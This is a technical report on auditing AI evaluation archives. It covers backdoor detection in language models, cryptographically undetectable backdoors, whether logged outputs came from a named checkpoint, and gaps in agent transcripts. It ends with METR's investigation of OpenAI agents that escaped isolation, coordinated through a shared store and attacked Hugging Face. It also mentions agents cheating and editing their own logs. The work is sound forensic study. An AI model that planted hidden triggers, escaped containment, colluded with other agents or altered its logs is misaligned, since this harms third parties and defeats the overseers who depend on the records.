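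Looking inside the model works much better once the analyst has a trigger to test. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, on models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. The researchers had trained these models to switch from English to French or German after a fixed phrase. Some features distinguished prompts with the phrase from other prompts almost perfectly, but these features did not always control the switch. A review, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), reports that simpler detectors called linear probes have reached an AUC above 0.99 on deliberately backdoored models, but that these results may not carry over to another model family or to a backdoor trained to evade the probe. Probes also rely on the model's activity while it misbehaves, so they can't detect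 a backdoor that no test prompt sets off.

Some backdoors have side effects that are visible without the trigger. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned language models, reports that some of its backdoored models scored very differently on truthfulness tests, and that models became easier to talk into breaking their rules. Such changes justify further checks, but ordinary fine-tuning can also cause them.

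### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners might close some of these gaps, but there is a mathematical limit to what they can achieve. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company can secretly build the model so that a tiny change to any application, such as altering the last digits of the amount, gets it approved. The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

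"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two results, which differ in how much of the model the examiner can see. One applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) if the examiner can only send it inputs and read the answers. The altered model checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature made with the attacker's key, and changes its answer if it does. To find an input that triggers the change, the examiner would in effect have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is practically impossible.

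The other result holds even if the examiner has all the weights and the training data, as an auditor with a complete archive might. It is narrower, covering only two simple kinds of network that start from a layer of random features. The attacker runs the unaltered training algorithm on unaltered data and manipulates only the random numbers, so a record of every training step would look correct unless someone had also checked where those numbers came from. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, including one about recovering a hidden pattern from noisy measurements.

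Later work extends the second result, but not to language models as developers normally train them. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) requires the honest developer to scramble the finished network with a cryptographic technique. This is unusual, so a scrambled network in an archive would itself be suspicious. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) has a proof that doesn't assume the person checking the network has limited computing power, but it applies to networks whose first layer compresses the input with random weights. The first layer of a typical language model is instead a table of learned values.

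*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that the barrier protecting cryptographic backdoors doesn't arise when an attacker can plant a backdoor only by adding training examples. The model must learn the trigger's rule from those examples, so the rule has to be one that an efficient algorithm can learn, which a signature check is not. However, someone looking for the trigger in an old checkpoint usually doesn't have those examples, and a rule that is learnable in principle can still take a lot of computation to find. The argument also doesn't cover attackers who edit weights directly, which anyone with write access to the archive could have done.

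These proofs don't settle whether a backdoor in an ordinary language model can be detected from its weights, but they are a good reason to reject any claim that a scan has certified a model as clean. In practice, an analyst should probably worry more about attacks like Khilar's, which required only a small change to the training objective and no cryptography.

### What tests of outputs can exclude

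Many audits judge a system by its answers without inspecting its weights. Su and colleagues built a benchmark, DIB-Bench, to measure how often this approach misses a change. They treat a deployed system as a stack of six parts: the model with its tokenizer, the system prompt, the tools, the document search, the software packages, and the code that edits the final output. Each altered system differs from the original in one of these parts. Only one of the six alterations, replacing the model with another, changes the weights. Su and colleagues ran 120 tasks on the original and each altered system, using three pairs of models and three random seeds, which gives 7,560 scored examples.

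| Evaluator | Accepted from original system | Accepted from altered systems | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 97.6% | 88.6% | 9.0 points |
| Strict rules | 85.4% | 73.1% | 12.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 99.9% | 89.3% | 10.6 points |
| GPT-5-nano as judge | 99.7% | 94.1% | 5.6 points |

Judging the quality of answers is a poor way to detect tampering, since most of the altered systems Su and colleagues tested still gave good answers. Asking GPT-5-nano directly for signs of tampering didn't help. It flagged 54.0% of the original system's outputs and 52.6% of those from the system with an altered prompt. Su and colleagues also conclude that stronger evaluators are worse at detecting tampering, but the evidence for this is weaker. Acceptance rates rise from the standard rules to GPT-5-nano, but the gap between the original and altered systems is a fairer measure, and that gap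 is slightly larger for Qwen3-8B than for the standard rules. Two language models are also too few to establish a trend.

Comparing the hash of each part with a list of expected hashes caught all six alterations. The design almost guaranteed this, because each alteration changed a part on the list. When Su and colleagues altered the chat template, which wasn't listed, all the hashes still matched. For the example archive, this check would need an older anchor.

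The argument about sample size starts from the average difference ε between the outputs of the two systems. An ε of 0 means that they respond identically to the prompts in question, while 1 means that their outputs never overlap. For any test that uses N outputs, Su and colleagues show that

chance of flagging the altered system − chance of flagging the original ≤ N × ε

If ε is 0.0001, a test with 100 outputs is at most one percentage point more likely to flag the altered system than the original. If ε is 0, the test is equally likely to flag either system, however many outputs it uses, because the examiner sees the same data either way. If ε is above 0, a large enough sample can always reveal the difference. For an ε of 0.01, about 74,000 outputs are enough for a 5% error rate, provided the examiner knows which difference to count.

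This theorem is true, but it covers only tests that draw their prompts from the same source, so it doesn't rule out success with different prompts or by inspecting the files. Su and colleagues also treat ε as 0 for a system whose prompt contained a hidden conditional instruction, because its decisions all matched the original's on the ordinary tasks. Matching decisions on 120 tasks don't establish that ε is 0, since a system that decides differently on 2% of such tasks would have about a 9% chance of passing. The instruction was effective when its trigger was present, with 48%, 81% and 100% of outputs harmful on the three models tested.

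An analyst can use the same arithmetic to report a clean test. Suppose "step_40000" answers 10,000 prompts without one bad output. If the true rate of bad outputs were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^10,000. Setting it to 5% gives the upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.03%

With 95% confidence, the model therefore gives a bad output on at most about 0.03% of prompts of this kind. This limit requires the 10,000 prompts to be independent draws from the kind of use the analyst wants to describe, so 100 questions asked 100 times each would not support it. The scorer also has to recognise bad outputs. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles to 0.06%. The archive's 500 answers, if all were harmless, would give a weaker limit of 0.6%.

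None of this limits what happens on prompts with an untested trigger. A model that misbehaves whenever a prompt contains "Quartz ledger:" passes all 10,000 prompts if none contains the phrase. Random guessing is unlikely to find the trigger, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion triggers of even two tokens. A tamperer who knows that auditors use a public benchmark can choose a phrase that doesn't occur in it. If no test prompt contains the trigger, the upper limit on the rate of harmful outputs for triggered prompts is 100%. If five of the 10,000 prompts contained it and all five outputs were harmless, the limit would still be 45%.

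## Whether logged outputs came from the named model

The archive's 500 answers are evidence about "step_40000" only if that checkpoint generated them, and so far the only link between the two is that they arrived together. An analyst who has both can use four tests to check whether the checkpoint generated the answers. It makes sense to start with the quickest, since finding a contradiction in minutes may save days of computing.

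| Check | Fields it needs | Faults it can find | Cost for 500 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | Counts, timestamps, token counts, versions | Wrong totals, impossible dates, another model's tokenizer | Minutes |
| Re-scoring | Raw outputs, correct answers, scorer | Edited scores, scorer bugs, a changed judge | Seconds with a fixed rule, or one judge call per answer |
| Token probabilities | Exact prompts, raw outputs, sampling settings | Another model's answers, edited text, wrong settings | Minutes on one GPU |
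| Re-running | Exact prompts, all settings, software versions | Scores that this checkpoint doesn't reach | Up to hours, multiplied by the number of repeats |

### Contradictions within the log

The scores for the 500 items should add up to the reported total, and no output should exceed the logged length limit. The test also can't have started before the harness version in the log was released.

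Token counts are especially useful. Many logs record how many tokens each answer took, so the analyst can tokenize the stored text with the checkpoint's own tokenizer and compare the counts. Suppose the log gives 212 tokens for an answer and the tokenizer produces 187. If most other answers are off by a similar proportion, a model with a different tokenizer probably wrote them. A difference of one or two tokens means little, because some software counts the end marker and a model occasionally produces a word from an unusual combination of tokens. Hidden reasoning can also raise the logged count.

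Generation speed can also help show whether the named model wrote the answers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the time per token depends mainly on how fast the processor can read the weights from memory. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has to read 14 gigabytes for each token. On a GPU that reads 3.3 terabytes per second, it can write a single answer at no more than about 240 tokens per second. If the timestamps imply 1,000 tokens per second, a smaller model may have written the answers, or the developer may have used several GPUs, compressed weights or software that drafts several tokens at once.

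These checks catch mix-ups and careless forgeries, but they miss a log made by running a different model with the same tokenizer through the same harness, because that log would also be consistent.

### Re-scoring the stored outputs

Re-scoring doesn't involve the tested model. If the scorer is a fixed rule, such as comparing the last number in the output with the correct answer, the same version must return the same 500 scores. Suppose the log has 356 correct answers and re-scoring finds 349. The analyst can read the items whose scores changed. They might all contain numbers like "1,000", which a newer scorer rejects because of the comma, or they might be plainly wrong answers that someone marked as right.

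Free-form answers often need a judge, usually another language model, and then the scores from a repeat test should not be expected to match the logged scores exactly. The provider may have updated or withdrawn the judge since the test, and the same judge can return different scores on different days. Replacing the judge can change the results considerably. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026), several readers looked for certain themes in the same stored messages. A language model agreed with the original human judge on 48 of 69 flagged cases, and a second person agreed on 19 of 28. Many of the disagreements arose because only the original judge had applied certain strict conventions.

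Running the judge twice on the stored outputs shows how much its scores vary between runs. If the two runs differ from each other on 20 of the 500 answers and from the logged scores on about 24, the logged scores look like another run of the same judge. If the runs differ from the logged scores on 90, either the judge has changed or someone has edited the scores, and the analyst has to read a sample of those 90 answers to find out which.

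### Probabilities of the logged tokens

To check which model wrote the outputs, the analyst can feed "step_40000" each prompt followed by its logged answer and read the probability it assigns to each token of the answer. The model processes the whole answer in one pass, and *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) puts the throughput at three to five times that of generating new text. When a model generates a new answer, one changed word near the start can alter everything after it. Scoring the logged answer avoids this common problem because every prediction starts from the logged text.

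At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable token, so every logged token should be the checkpoint's most probable token or nearly tied with it. If the checkpoint gives a logged token a probability of 2% and another token 90%, rounding can't explain the mismatch. The text, the prompt, the settings or the model must differ from what the log records.

At higher temperatures, a model legitimately picks unlikely tokens now and then, so the analyst has to compare the amount of surprise with the amount to expect. The surprisal of a token is s = −ln(probability). From the checkpoint's probabilities for all possible tokens, the analyst can also calculate the average surprisal H and the variance σ² at each position. *API-TAIL* (2026), an auditing method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, combines these into one score per answer:

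z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

For an answer with an expected total surprisal of 100 and a total variance of 196, an actual total of 107 gives z = 0.5, which is ordinary for the right model. A total of 156 gives z = 4. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the right model would produce a z that high or higher about once in 30,000 answers.

Undocumented settings can also raise the scores, so the API-TAIL software first finds the temperature at which the whole batch's scores centre on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares that count with the counts the claimed model produces under 16 to 19 plausible configurations, including different temperatures, repetition penalties and a default system prompt. TokenRhythm designed this test for checking commercial services, but the test requires only the texts and the claimed model's weights, and the archive contains both.

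On 26 services that appeared to be honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The company also simulated audits of 200 answers in which about a tenth came from a substitute model. Across 16 combinations of substitute and test setting, the median detection rate was 99%. The method did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, served by the developer. It never detected this substitute when it supplied a tenth of the answers, and detected it 7% of the time when it supplied a quarter. When another provider served the same old release and it supplied a tenth of the answers, the detection rate was 69%.

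People are likely to confuse closely related checkpoints in an archive. If the analyst has checkpoints from both step 39,000 and step 40,000, comparing the total log-probability each gives to the logged text is a more sensitive test. Let D be the true model's average lead per token. Over N tokens, the expected lead is N × D, with a standard deviation of roughly √(2ND) if the two models are very similar. With 500 answers of 200 tokens each and a D of only 0.001, the lead would be about 100, with a standard deviation of 14. This calculation assumes that the model sampled at temperature 1 without excluding unlikely tokens. The comparison only ranks the candidates the analyst has, and the text could have come from a checkpoint that nobody kept.

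Average surprisal is easy to manipulate. Karvonen and colleagues compressed the weights of Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits and adjusted the temperature until the average surprisal matched that of the original. The measure could then distinguish the compressed model from the original only slightly better than chance.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, is much harder to fool, but it needs the random seed. Many engines (programs that run a trained model) pick a token by adding random noise to each token's raw score:

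chosen token = the one with the largest (raw score + temperature × noise)

The seed determines the noise, so a verifier who has the seed can repeat the draw. Suppose tokens A and B have raw scores of 2.0 and 1.5, the seed gives them noise of 0.1 and 0.9, and the temperature is 1. B wins because its total is 2.4 and A's is 2.1. The discrepancy is zero if the log contains B and 0.3 if it contains A, which is more than rounding would normally cause. In the experiments, honest runs matched the verifier's token more than 98% of the time. Token-DiFR detected the 4-bit compression almost perfectly with 300 tokens, but needed 1,000 to 5,000 to detect compression of the model's working memory, which is subtler. On a larger Qwen model, honest runs on different GPUs varied so much that the simplest version of the method failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

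An old log may contain a seed, but the analyst also needs software that generates the same noise from it. If either is missing, the analyst can fall back on average surprisal, which requires five to ten times as many tokens to detect faults such as compression.

### Why an honest re-run differs

Re-running the 500 questions will often produce different answers even if the log is genuine. At a temperature above 0 without a fixed seed, the model picks its words partly at random, so the answers are expected to vary. Even at temperature 0, they can change because of the same rounding differences that affect repeated training. Engines usually process several users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the processor adds numbers, which affects the rounding. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by He and Thinking Machines Lab in which one prompt, sent 1,000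 times to the same model at temperature 0, produced 80 different answers.

Rounding matters only where two tokens are nearly tied. Cooper and colleagues found that the top token was no more than about 10% likelier than the runner-up at about 1% of positions, or around ten positions in a 1,000-token answer. Moving to a different type of GPU typically shifted the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities by 6%. When they ran three models on four benchmarks at temperature 0, in bfloat16 and on three types of GPU, the answer text differed between at least one pair of GPUs for 31% to 100% of the problems. Repeated runs on the same GPU also differed in up to 25% of comparisons because the batches differed.

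Calculating in 32-bit precision reduced the differences between GPUs to at most 0.51% of problems. Cooper and colleagues also fixed the order of additions in the largest layers, and then only one problem on one benchmark still differed. An analyst can use such software to make the re-run repeatable, but it won't make the re-run match an old log that the developer produced with ordinary arithmetic.

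Scores vary too, but less than texts do, because a changed text often leads to the same final answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. According to Cooper and colleagues, accuracy on AIME 2024, a contest with 30 maths problems, varied by up to 9%, or about three problems.

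The choice of engine can have a larger effect than the hardware. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), Pape, Evertz and Schönherr ran five open models on six engines with the same prompts and GPU, at temperature 0 and one request at a time. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights scored 78.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with the reference software and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular engine for personal computers. Two hidden defaults explained much of the gap. Ollama added a start-of-text marker to the prompt, and removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points. Ollama also penalised repeated words, and turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points.

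Each engine usually got an identical score in all twelve repeated runs, so repeating the test on Ollama alone would not have exposed the problem. Smaller numerical effects remained even without the defaults. Changing how one engine resolved exact ties moved a score by 3.5 points on a 198-question benchmark, a difference of seven questions.

If the log doesn't name the engine, a published paper may not name it either. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 papers that ran open models locally without sharing code, and only 36% of them named the engine. Ollama normally downloads its own converted copy of a model. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) points out that score differences between Ollama and other engines therefore reflect both the software and slightly different weights.

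The prompt may also have changed. The chat template of Llama 3.2 inserts today's date, and in tests that ran over two days, Cooper and colleagues saw differences of up to 37.6% between GPUs that would otherwise have agreed completely. Anyone who re-runs a 2024 log should therefore set the date back to 2024. A newer harness can also change the wording of the prompt. It can change the rule for extracting answers too, so the analyst should use the same scorer for the logged and re-run outputs.

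### The 500 answers re-run

Suppose re-scoring confirms the log's 356 correct answers, and "step_40000" gets 342 right when the analyst re-runs the questions:

| | Correct in re-run | Wrong in re-run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct in log** | 316 | 40 | 356 |
| **Wrong in log** | 26 | 118 | 144 |
| **Total** | 342 | 158 | 500 |

Only the 66 questions that changed can show whether one run did better than the other. If the same model wrote both sets of answers under equivalent conditions, each of these questions was equally likely to change in either direction. The p-value is therefore the chance that 66 tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 40 to 26:

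p = 2 × [C(66,0) + C(66,1) + … + C(66,26)] / 2^66 ≈ 0.11

Here C(66,k) is the number of ways to get k heads in 66 tosses. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine, so the gap of 14 questions doesn't show that the log is false. The estimated difference is 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 6.0. A split of 42 to 24 would have given a p-value of about 0.04.

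The test requires the score on every question, which is one reason Pape and colleagues ask researchers to publish these scores. With only the two totals, the analyst would have to treat the runs as separate samples. That gives a p-value of about 0.33 and would miss many real differences.

A p-value of 0.11 doesn't prove that the log is genuine either. An honest log could also have had 342 correct answers, with 26 questions changing in each direction. If someone then replaced 14 answers that were wrong in both runs with correct ones, the result would be exactly the table above. Re-scoring wouldn't reveal the change, because the new answers are correct, but the token probabilities might reveal it.

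The answers could also come from another model of similar ability. If two unrelated models each get 70% of the 500 questions right and their errors are independent, one will be right and the other wrong on about 210 questions. If those 210 split evenly between the two models, the p-value would be 1. The number of changed questions is therefore worth checking separately, ideally against a second re-run of "step_40000". If the two re-runs differ from each other on about 60 questions, a log that differs on 66 looks like another run of the same checkpoint. If they differ on only ten, something other than ordinary variation between runs must explain the log's 66.

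The cause may just be the engine, the software used to run the model. On GSM8K, 27% of the DeepSeek model's answers changed when it ran on Ollama instead of the reference software. If the log doesn't include the engine, the second re-run should use a different engine from the first.

### Changing the test with the model held fixed

A re-run can also fail because the test itself has changed. In a July 2026 study, Bronder had GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, play a text adventure and declare how its quest had ended, while the game engine recorded the actual outcome. At first the only verdicts allowed were "complete" and "unreachable", and the model declared one of them in 38 of 40 games. Bronder then allowed a third verdict, "incomplete", and ran the same four game worlds ten times each. This time the model declared "complete" or "unreachable" in 7 of 40 games, and 28 games ended as "incomplete".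 The two series ran at different times on a hosted model, so a change by the provider could explain part of the difference.

In another comparison, Bronder added one sentence telling the player that only a particular move completes the quest and that declaring it complete doesn't. False verdicts fell from 18 of 59 games to 0 of 58, but much of the drop came from the player giving verdicts in fewer games. Among games with a verdict, 18 of 43 verdicts were false before the change and 0 of 10 after. These figures come from one model in one game, and the effects may differ in size in other tests. Even with nothing changed, though, three of the four worlds produced no verdict that recurred in at least eight of ten runs.

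Some recorded verdicts also didn't come from the player. In 11 of 256 games, the player hadn't clearly declared an ending. In one of these games, the player wrote "But I do not halt yet", but the language model that translated messages into moves recorded a claim of completion with 75% confidence. An analyst would find this mismatch by comparing the score field with the raw text, but not by comparing totals from two runs.

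Bronder's released logs show how to connect results to code. Each log contains the identifier of the Git commit that ran and a flag for uncommitted changes, and a published manifest lists the SHA-256 digest of every log. A reader can check the logs against the manifest, retrieve the code and recompute the tables. In the main series with three verdicts, the decision rules were committed 18 seconds before the run started, and the log contains that commit's identifier.

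For the games with the added sentence, the flag shows uncommitted changes, so the commit may not contain exactly the code that ran. The author also controls the commit dates, and the manifest protects the logs only against changes made after its publication. Bronder plans to add cryptographic timestamps and outside registration in the next series.

### Models behind an interface

When a log names a commercial model, the analyst usually has no weights and can only send prompts and collect answers. In 2025, Gao and colleagues proposed model equality testing for this situation. It is a two-sample test, which means that it compares two sets of answers to the same prompts and estimates how likely they are to differ as much as they do if one distribution produced both. The test measures how often two answers have the same character or token in the same position, then combines the average similarities:

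difference = (similarity within set A) + (similarity within set B) − 2 × (similarity between A and B)

If the average similarity is 0.30 within each set and 0.26 between them, the difference is 0.30 + 0.30 − (2 × 0.26) = 0.08. To judge whether chance could explain a difference that large, the analyst can pool the answers to each prompt, split them at random many times and recalculate the difference each time. *AgentProv* (2026), a paper on auditing agent services, reports that Gao and colleagues' test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models.

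A flag doesn't necessarily mean fraud. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that such a test examines a model as a company serves it, including its numerical precision and settings, and that text alone can't show which part changed or whether the change was deliberate.

The rank-based uniformity test requires a local copy of the claimed model. For each prompt, the tester generates about 100 answers locally and finds where the service's answer ranks among them by probability. If the service's answers and the local answers come from the same distribution, the ranks should spread evenly from 1 to 101. The test would also work on the example archive, because it needs only one logged answer per prompt. For 500 prompts, the tester would have to generate about 50,000 new answers.

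The evidence on how well these tests work is mixed. The rank test's developers reported that it detected more substitutions than Gao and colleagues' test. TokenRhythm adapted both tests to compare them with its own product, and in its main settings neither ever detected a substitute model that wrote a tenth of 200 answers. However, the company had first raised both tests' thresholds so that they would accept the full range of legitimate settings, which makes small differences harder to detect. A log that comes entirely from another model should be easier to detect than one in which another model wrote a tenth of the answers.

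A log from 2024 could be genuine even if it doesn't match today's answers, because the service may have changed since the test. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to monitor such changes by sampling the service at the start and again later. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that needs only the highest probabilities for a single output token, though these also vary between identical requests. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses one-token answers to prompts such as a request for a random number, because models differ in which answers they give most often. All three methods are useful only if someone collected suitable samples at the time of the test. An ordinary log usually has one answer per prompt, which is too few to measure how similar repeated answers are to each other.

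### Evidence that has to exist before the test

Better evidence is available to people who prepare for it, but none of it can be added to an old log.

The simplest preparation is to record each run automatically. *Caleta* (Fisa, 2026) presents a program that starts a local engine and records the settings and the digests of the model and the engine. Fisa says the record doesn't prove to an outsider that the run took place, because the program doesn't sign it. The record also leaves out prompts and answers by default, to protect privacy, so it could not have tied the 500 answers to a checkpoint.

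Hardware attestation adds a signature that the operator can't easily fake. A processor hashes the software it loads into a protected area and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. *One Token Is Enough* cites Cai and colleagues, who turned to attestation because simple comparisons of outputs fail when the outputs vary for harmless reasons. For an evaluation, the signed statement would have to cover the weights, the harness, the test items and the outputs. The reader also has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken into the chip.

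A provider can also save fingerprints of the model's internal activity during the run, which a verifier can recompute later. Karvonen and colleagues used such fingerprints to detect 4-bit compression from two tokens. But the fingerprints don't show that the model wrote the text, because somebody could write the answers by hand, pass them through the right model and save fingerprints that match perfectly.

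*IMMACULATE* (2026) measures how far a run deviates from an ideal full-precision run. Deviations caused only by rounding should follow a stable pattern, while those caused by a substituted model should not.

Zero-knowledge proofs give the strongest guarantee. They let a provider prove mathematically that a model with particular weights produced an output, without revealing the weights. They are still too slow to be practical, judging by the figures that Karvonen and colleagues cite, where one system took about 2,646 seconds per token for a Llama model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, proving 500 answers of 200 tokens each would take more than eight years on one such setup. Even a valid proof would cover only the calculation, so the provider could still run the test several times and prove only the best result.

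Commit-reveal schemes address a different problem, that a judge may have information about which model wrote the answer it is scoring. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) describes a scheme in which a judge model scores an anonymous answer, combines the score with a secret random number and publishes a hash of the two on a blockchain. The judge receives the name of the model that wrote the answer only after publishing the hash. It later publishes the score and the random number, and anyone can check that they produce the same hash. The random number stops outsiders from working out the score early by hashing every possible score.

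Their evidence that judges need this protection is weak. They compared scores on 58 questions with and without the name of each answer's author. On the 29 subjective questions, they tested 18 pairs of judge and author and found two with p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one. The lower p-value was 0.0042, which is still above 0.0028, the usual threshold after correcting for 18 tests. The scheme also can't detect what happens before the digest appears, so an operator could run the judge privately with the names visible until it gave a convenient score, and then commit to that score.

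## Missing and altered records in evaluation logs

Re-scoring and token probabilities test the text that survives in a log. They can't reveal a run that somebody left out, or the last hour of a run whose recording stopped early. This limitation matters most for the archive's 1,000 agent runs, because agent transcripts are often too long to read in full. People work from selections, searches and summaries, which can mislead even if every line in the files is accurate.

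### How accurate records mislead

The earlier example, in which deleting 200 failures raised a success rate from 50% to 60%, is the simplest case of selection. Selection can happen without bad faith. If a team investigating cheating saved every run in which an agent cheated but only a few of the others, cheating would be much more common in the saved runs than in the full set.

A truncated transcript omits whatever happened after the recording stopped. Suppose an agent works honestly for 90 steps, makes no progress, and looks up the answer at step 95. If the recording stopped at step 90, the transcript shows only honest work. Agents probably try shortcuts more often after the honest route has failed, so misconduct may be more common in the missing end of a run than in the recorded part.

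Lost timestamps matter most when an analyst compares several transcripts. Within one transcript, the order of the steps is usually preserved without them. But if two agents submitted the same unusual solution, the analyst needs the timestamps to determine which could have copied the other.

A keyword search can miss relevant files when agents use different words from the investigator. For example, a search for "password" won't find the log of an agent that read the password from a settings file and called it a "token".

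A log can also lack warnings because the system wasn't recording them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case involving contractors' chats rather than evaluations. A setting that stopped the filters from blocking messages also stopped them from logging what they flagged. Anyone who later counted the warnings would have found none, and could easily have concluded that the chats contained nothing to flag.

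Finally, an agent being evaluated may be able to change its own evaluation logs if it can run commands on the computer where they are stored.

### Estimating how much is missing

An analyst can't tell from a log alone how much is missing from it, so they need a separate list of the same events. This could come from the model provider's billing records, the schedule of runs on a computing cluster, or the access log of a server that the agents used.

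Suppose the agents in the archive saved their work to a shared code server, and its access log survives. The analyst draws 100 entries at random and looks in the transcripts for the action behind each one. With invented figures, say the search finds 92. For a share p found in a sample of n, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. With p = 0.92 and n = 100, this is (0.939 ± 0.057) / 1.038, or about 85% to 96%. The transcripts therefore probably contain between 85% and 96% of the actions that the server recorded.

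The formula assumes that the 100 entries are independent. If they came from 20 runs, with five entries each, entries from the same run may be present or missing together. With a correlation of 0.5 between entries from the same run, the sample is equivalent to 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 33 independent entries, and the interval widens to 78–97%. Drawing at most one entry from each run avoids this, but the result then describes runs rather than actions.

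Matching errors can make the estimate of missing records too high if a hurried search overlooks actions that are in the transcripts, or too low if loose matching criteria accept a similar action by another agent. Counting exact matches separately from probable ones helps.

The estimate also covers only what the server could have recorded, so an agent that never contacted it can't appear in the sample. Coverage of 92% doesn't show what was in the missing 8%. If crashes removed those records at random, the remaining records may still be representative, but not if the agents' own behaviour caused the crashes.

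### How METR got its transcripts from OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared software store, and about 700 joined the attack. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the three investigators got the data and what they couldn't verify.

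OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and selected the transcripts. The set grew as METR asked for more:

| Stage | Transcripts | How OpenAI selected them | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of first visit, late July | About 80 | Selection by OpenAI | Not estimated |
| Later in first visit, and second visit | About 285 | Search for signs of the steps in the break-in | Roughly 30% of agent activity in the attack |
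| Third visit, mid-August | About 1,300 | Added runs that mentioned the main message board's location | A bit over 90% of agent activity on the board |

After the first visit, METR proposed collecting a wider set of data but offered to continue with the existing set if its report stated the limitations. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing set, saying that the wider collection would take much more time.

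METR then estimated how much it was missing. It drew 100 messages at random from a copy of the board, leaving out fragments of shared files, and looked for the agents that had written the messages. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR found the writers of only three of those in the 285 transcripts. OpenAI searched more closely and found the writers of six of the same 15. By the formula above, three out of 15 gives an interval of about 7% to 45%, and six out of 15 gives 20% to 64%. The result depended heavily on how thorough the search was, even with the same messages and transcripts.

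OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. It estimated the true share at roughly 30%, because the search had missed some matches. A draft written at that stage would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity, even though the 285 transcripts came from a search for several different signs of the attack.

OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. They came from a single search for the board's location in ExploitGym runs by two models between 7 and 13 July. An outsider can understand and criticise a selection rule like this more easily than a long list of clues.

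The selection also determines what any percentage means. About 58% of the agents that used the board joined the attack. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so no more than a few percent of all agents joined. A report could correctly give either figure if it specifies which agents it counts.

### Tracing 100 messages

METR drew a new sample of 100 messages for the larger set and had an AI system search every transcript for the action that wrote each one. The system found the exact action for 93 messages. For six others it found only the responsible agent, and for the last one it found no source.

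The six partial matches suggest that parts of some transcripts are missing. Some of the messages appeared after their agent's transcript ended, in one case about three and a half hours later. Others came from periods that a reset had erased by returning the agent's environment to an earlier state. METR estimated by a separate method that resets had removed 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

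METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it. The intervals are about 95–99.8% for the 99 matches METR found in a sample of 100, and 86–97% for the 93 that were exact. "Well over 95%" is therefore a reasonable best estimate, but the sample alone doesn't rule out 95%. The 93 exact matches are stronger evidence than the other six, because METR had told the AI system to try creative methods when its first search failed, and such methods can produce false matches.

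The sample consisted of messages, so agents that wrote more messages counted for more. If 50 agents had written one message each and all their transcripts were missing, the log would lack about 4% of the 1,200 agents but less than 0.1% of the messages. A sample of 100 messages would almost certainly not reveal this.

The agents had also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that went through the shared software store. METR considered this plausible but didn't check it carefully. Agents exchanged some files through outside services too. METR's scans of the transcripts suggested that these channels carried a small minority of the relevant communication.

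### Rebuilding the timestamps

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those times within its time and computing limits. METR instead looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and spaced the actions evenly between those moments.

Suppose an agent's transcript shows a clock time of 14:00 at entry 200 and 14:40 at entry 300. Interpolating by entry number gives 14:20 for entry 250. If one command soon after entry 200 took 30 minutes and the other steps were quick, the true time was about 14:35, so the estimate is about 15 minutes early.

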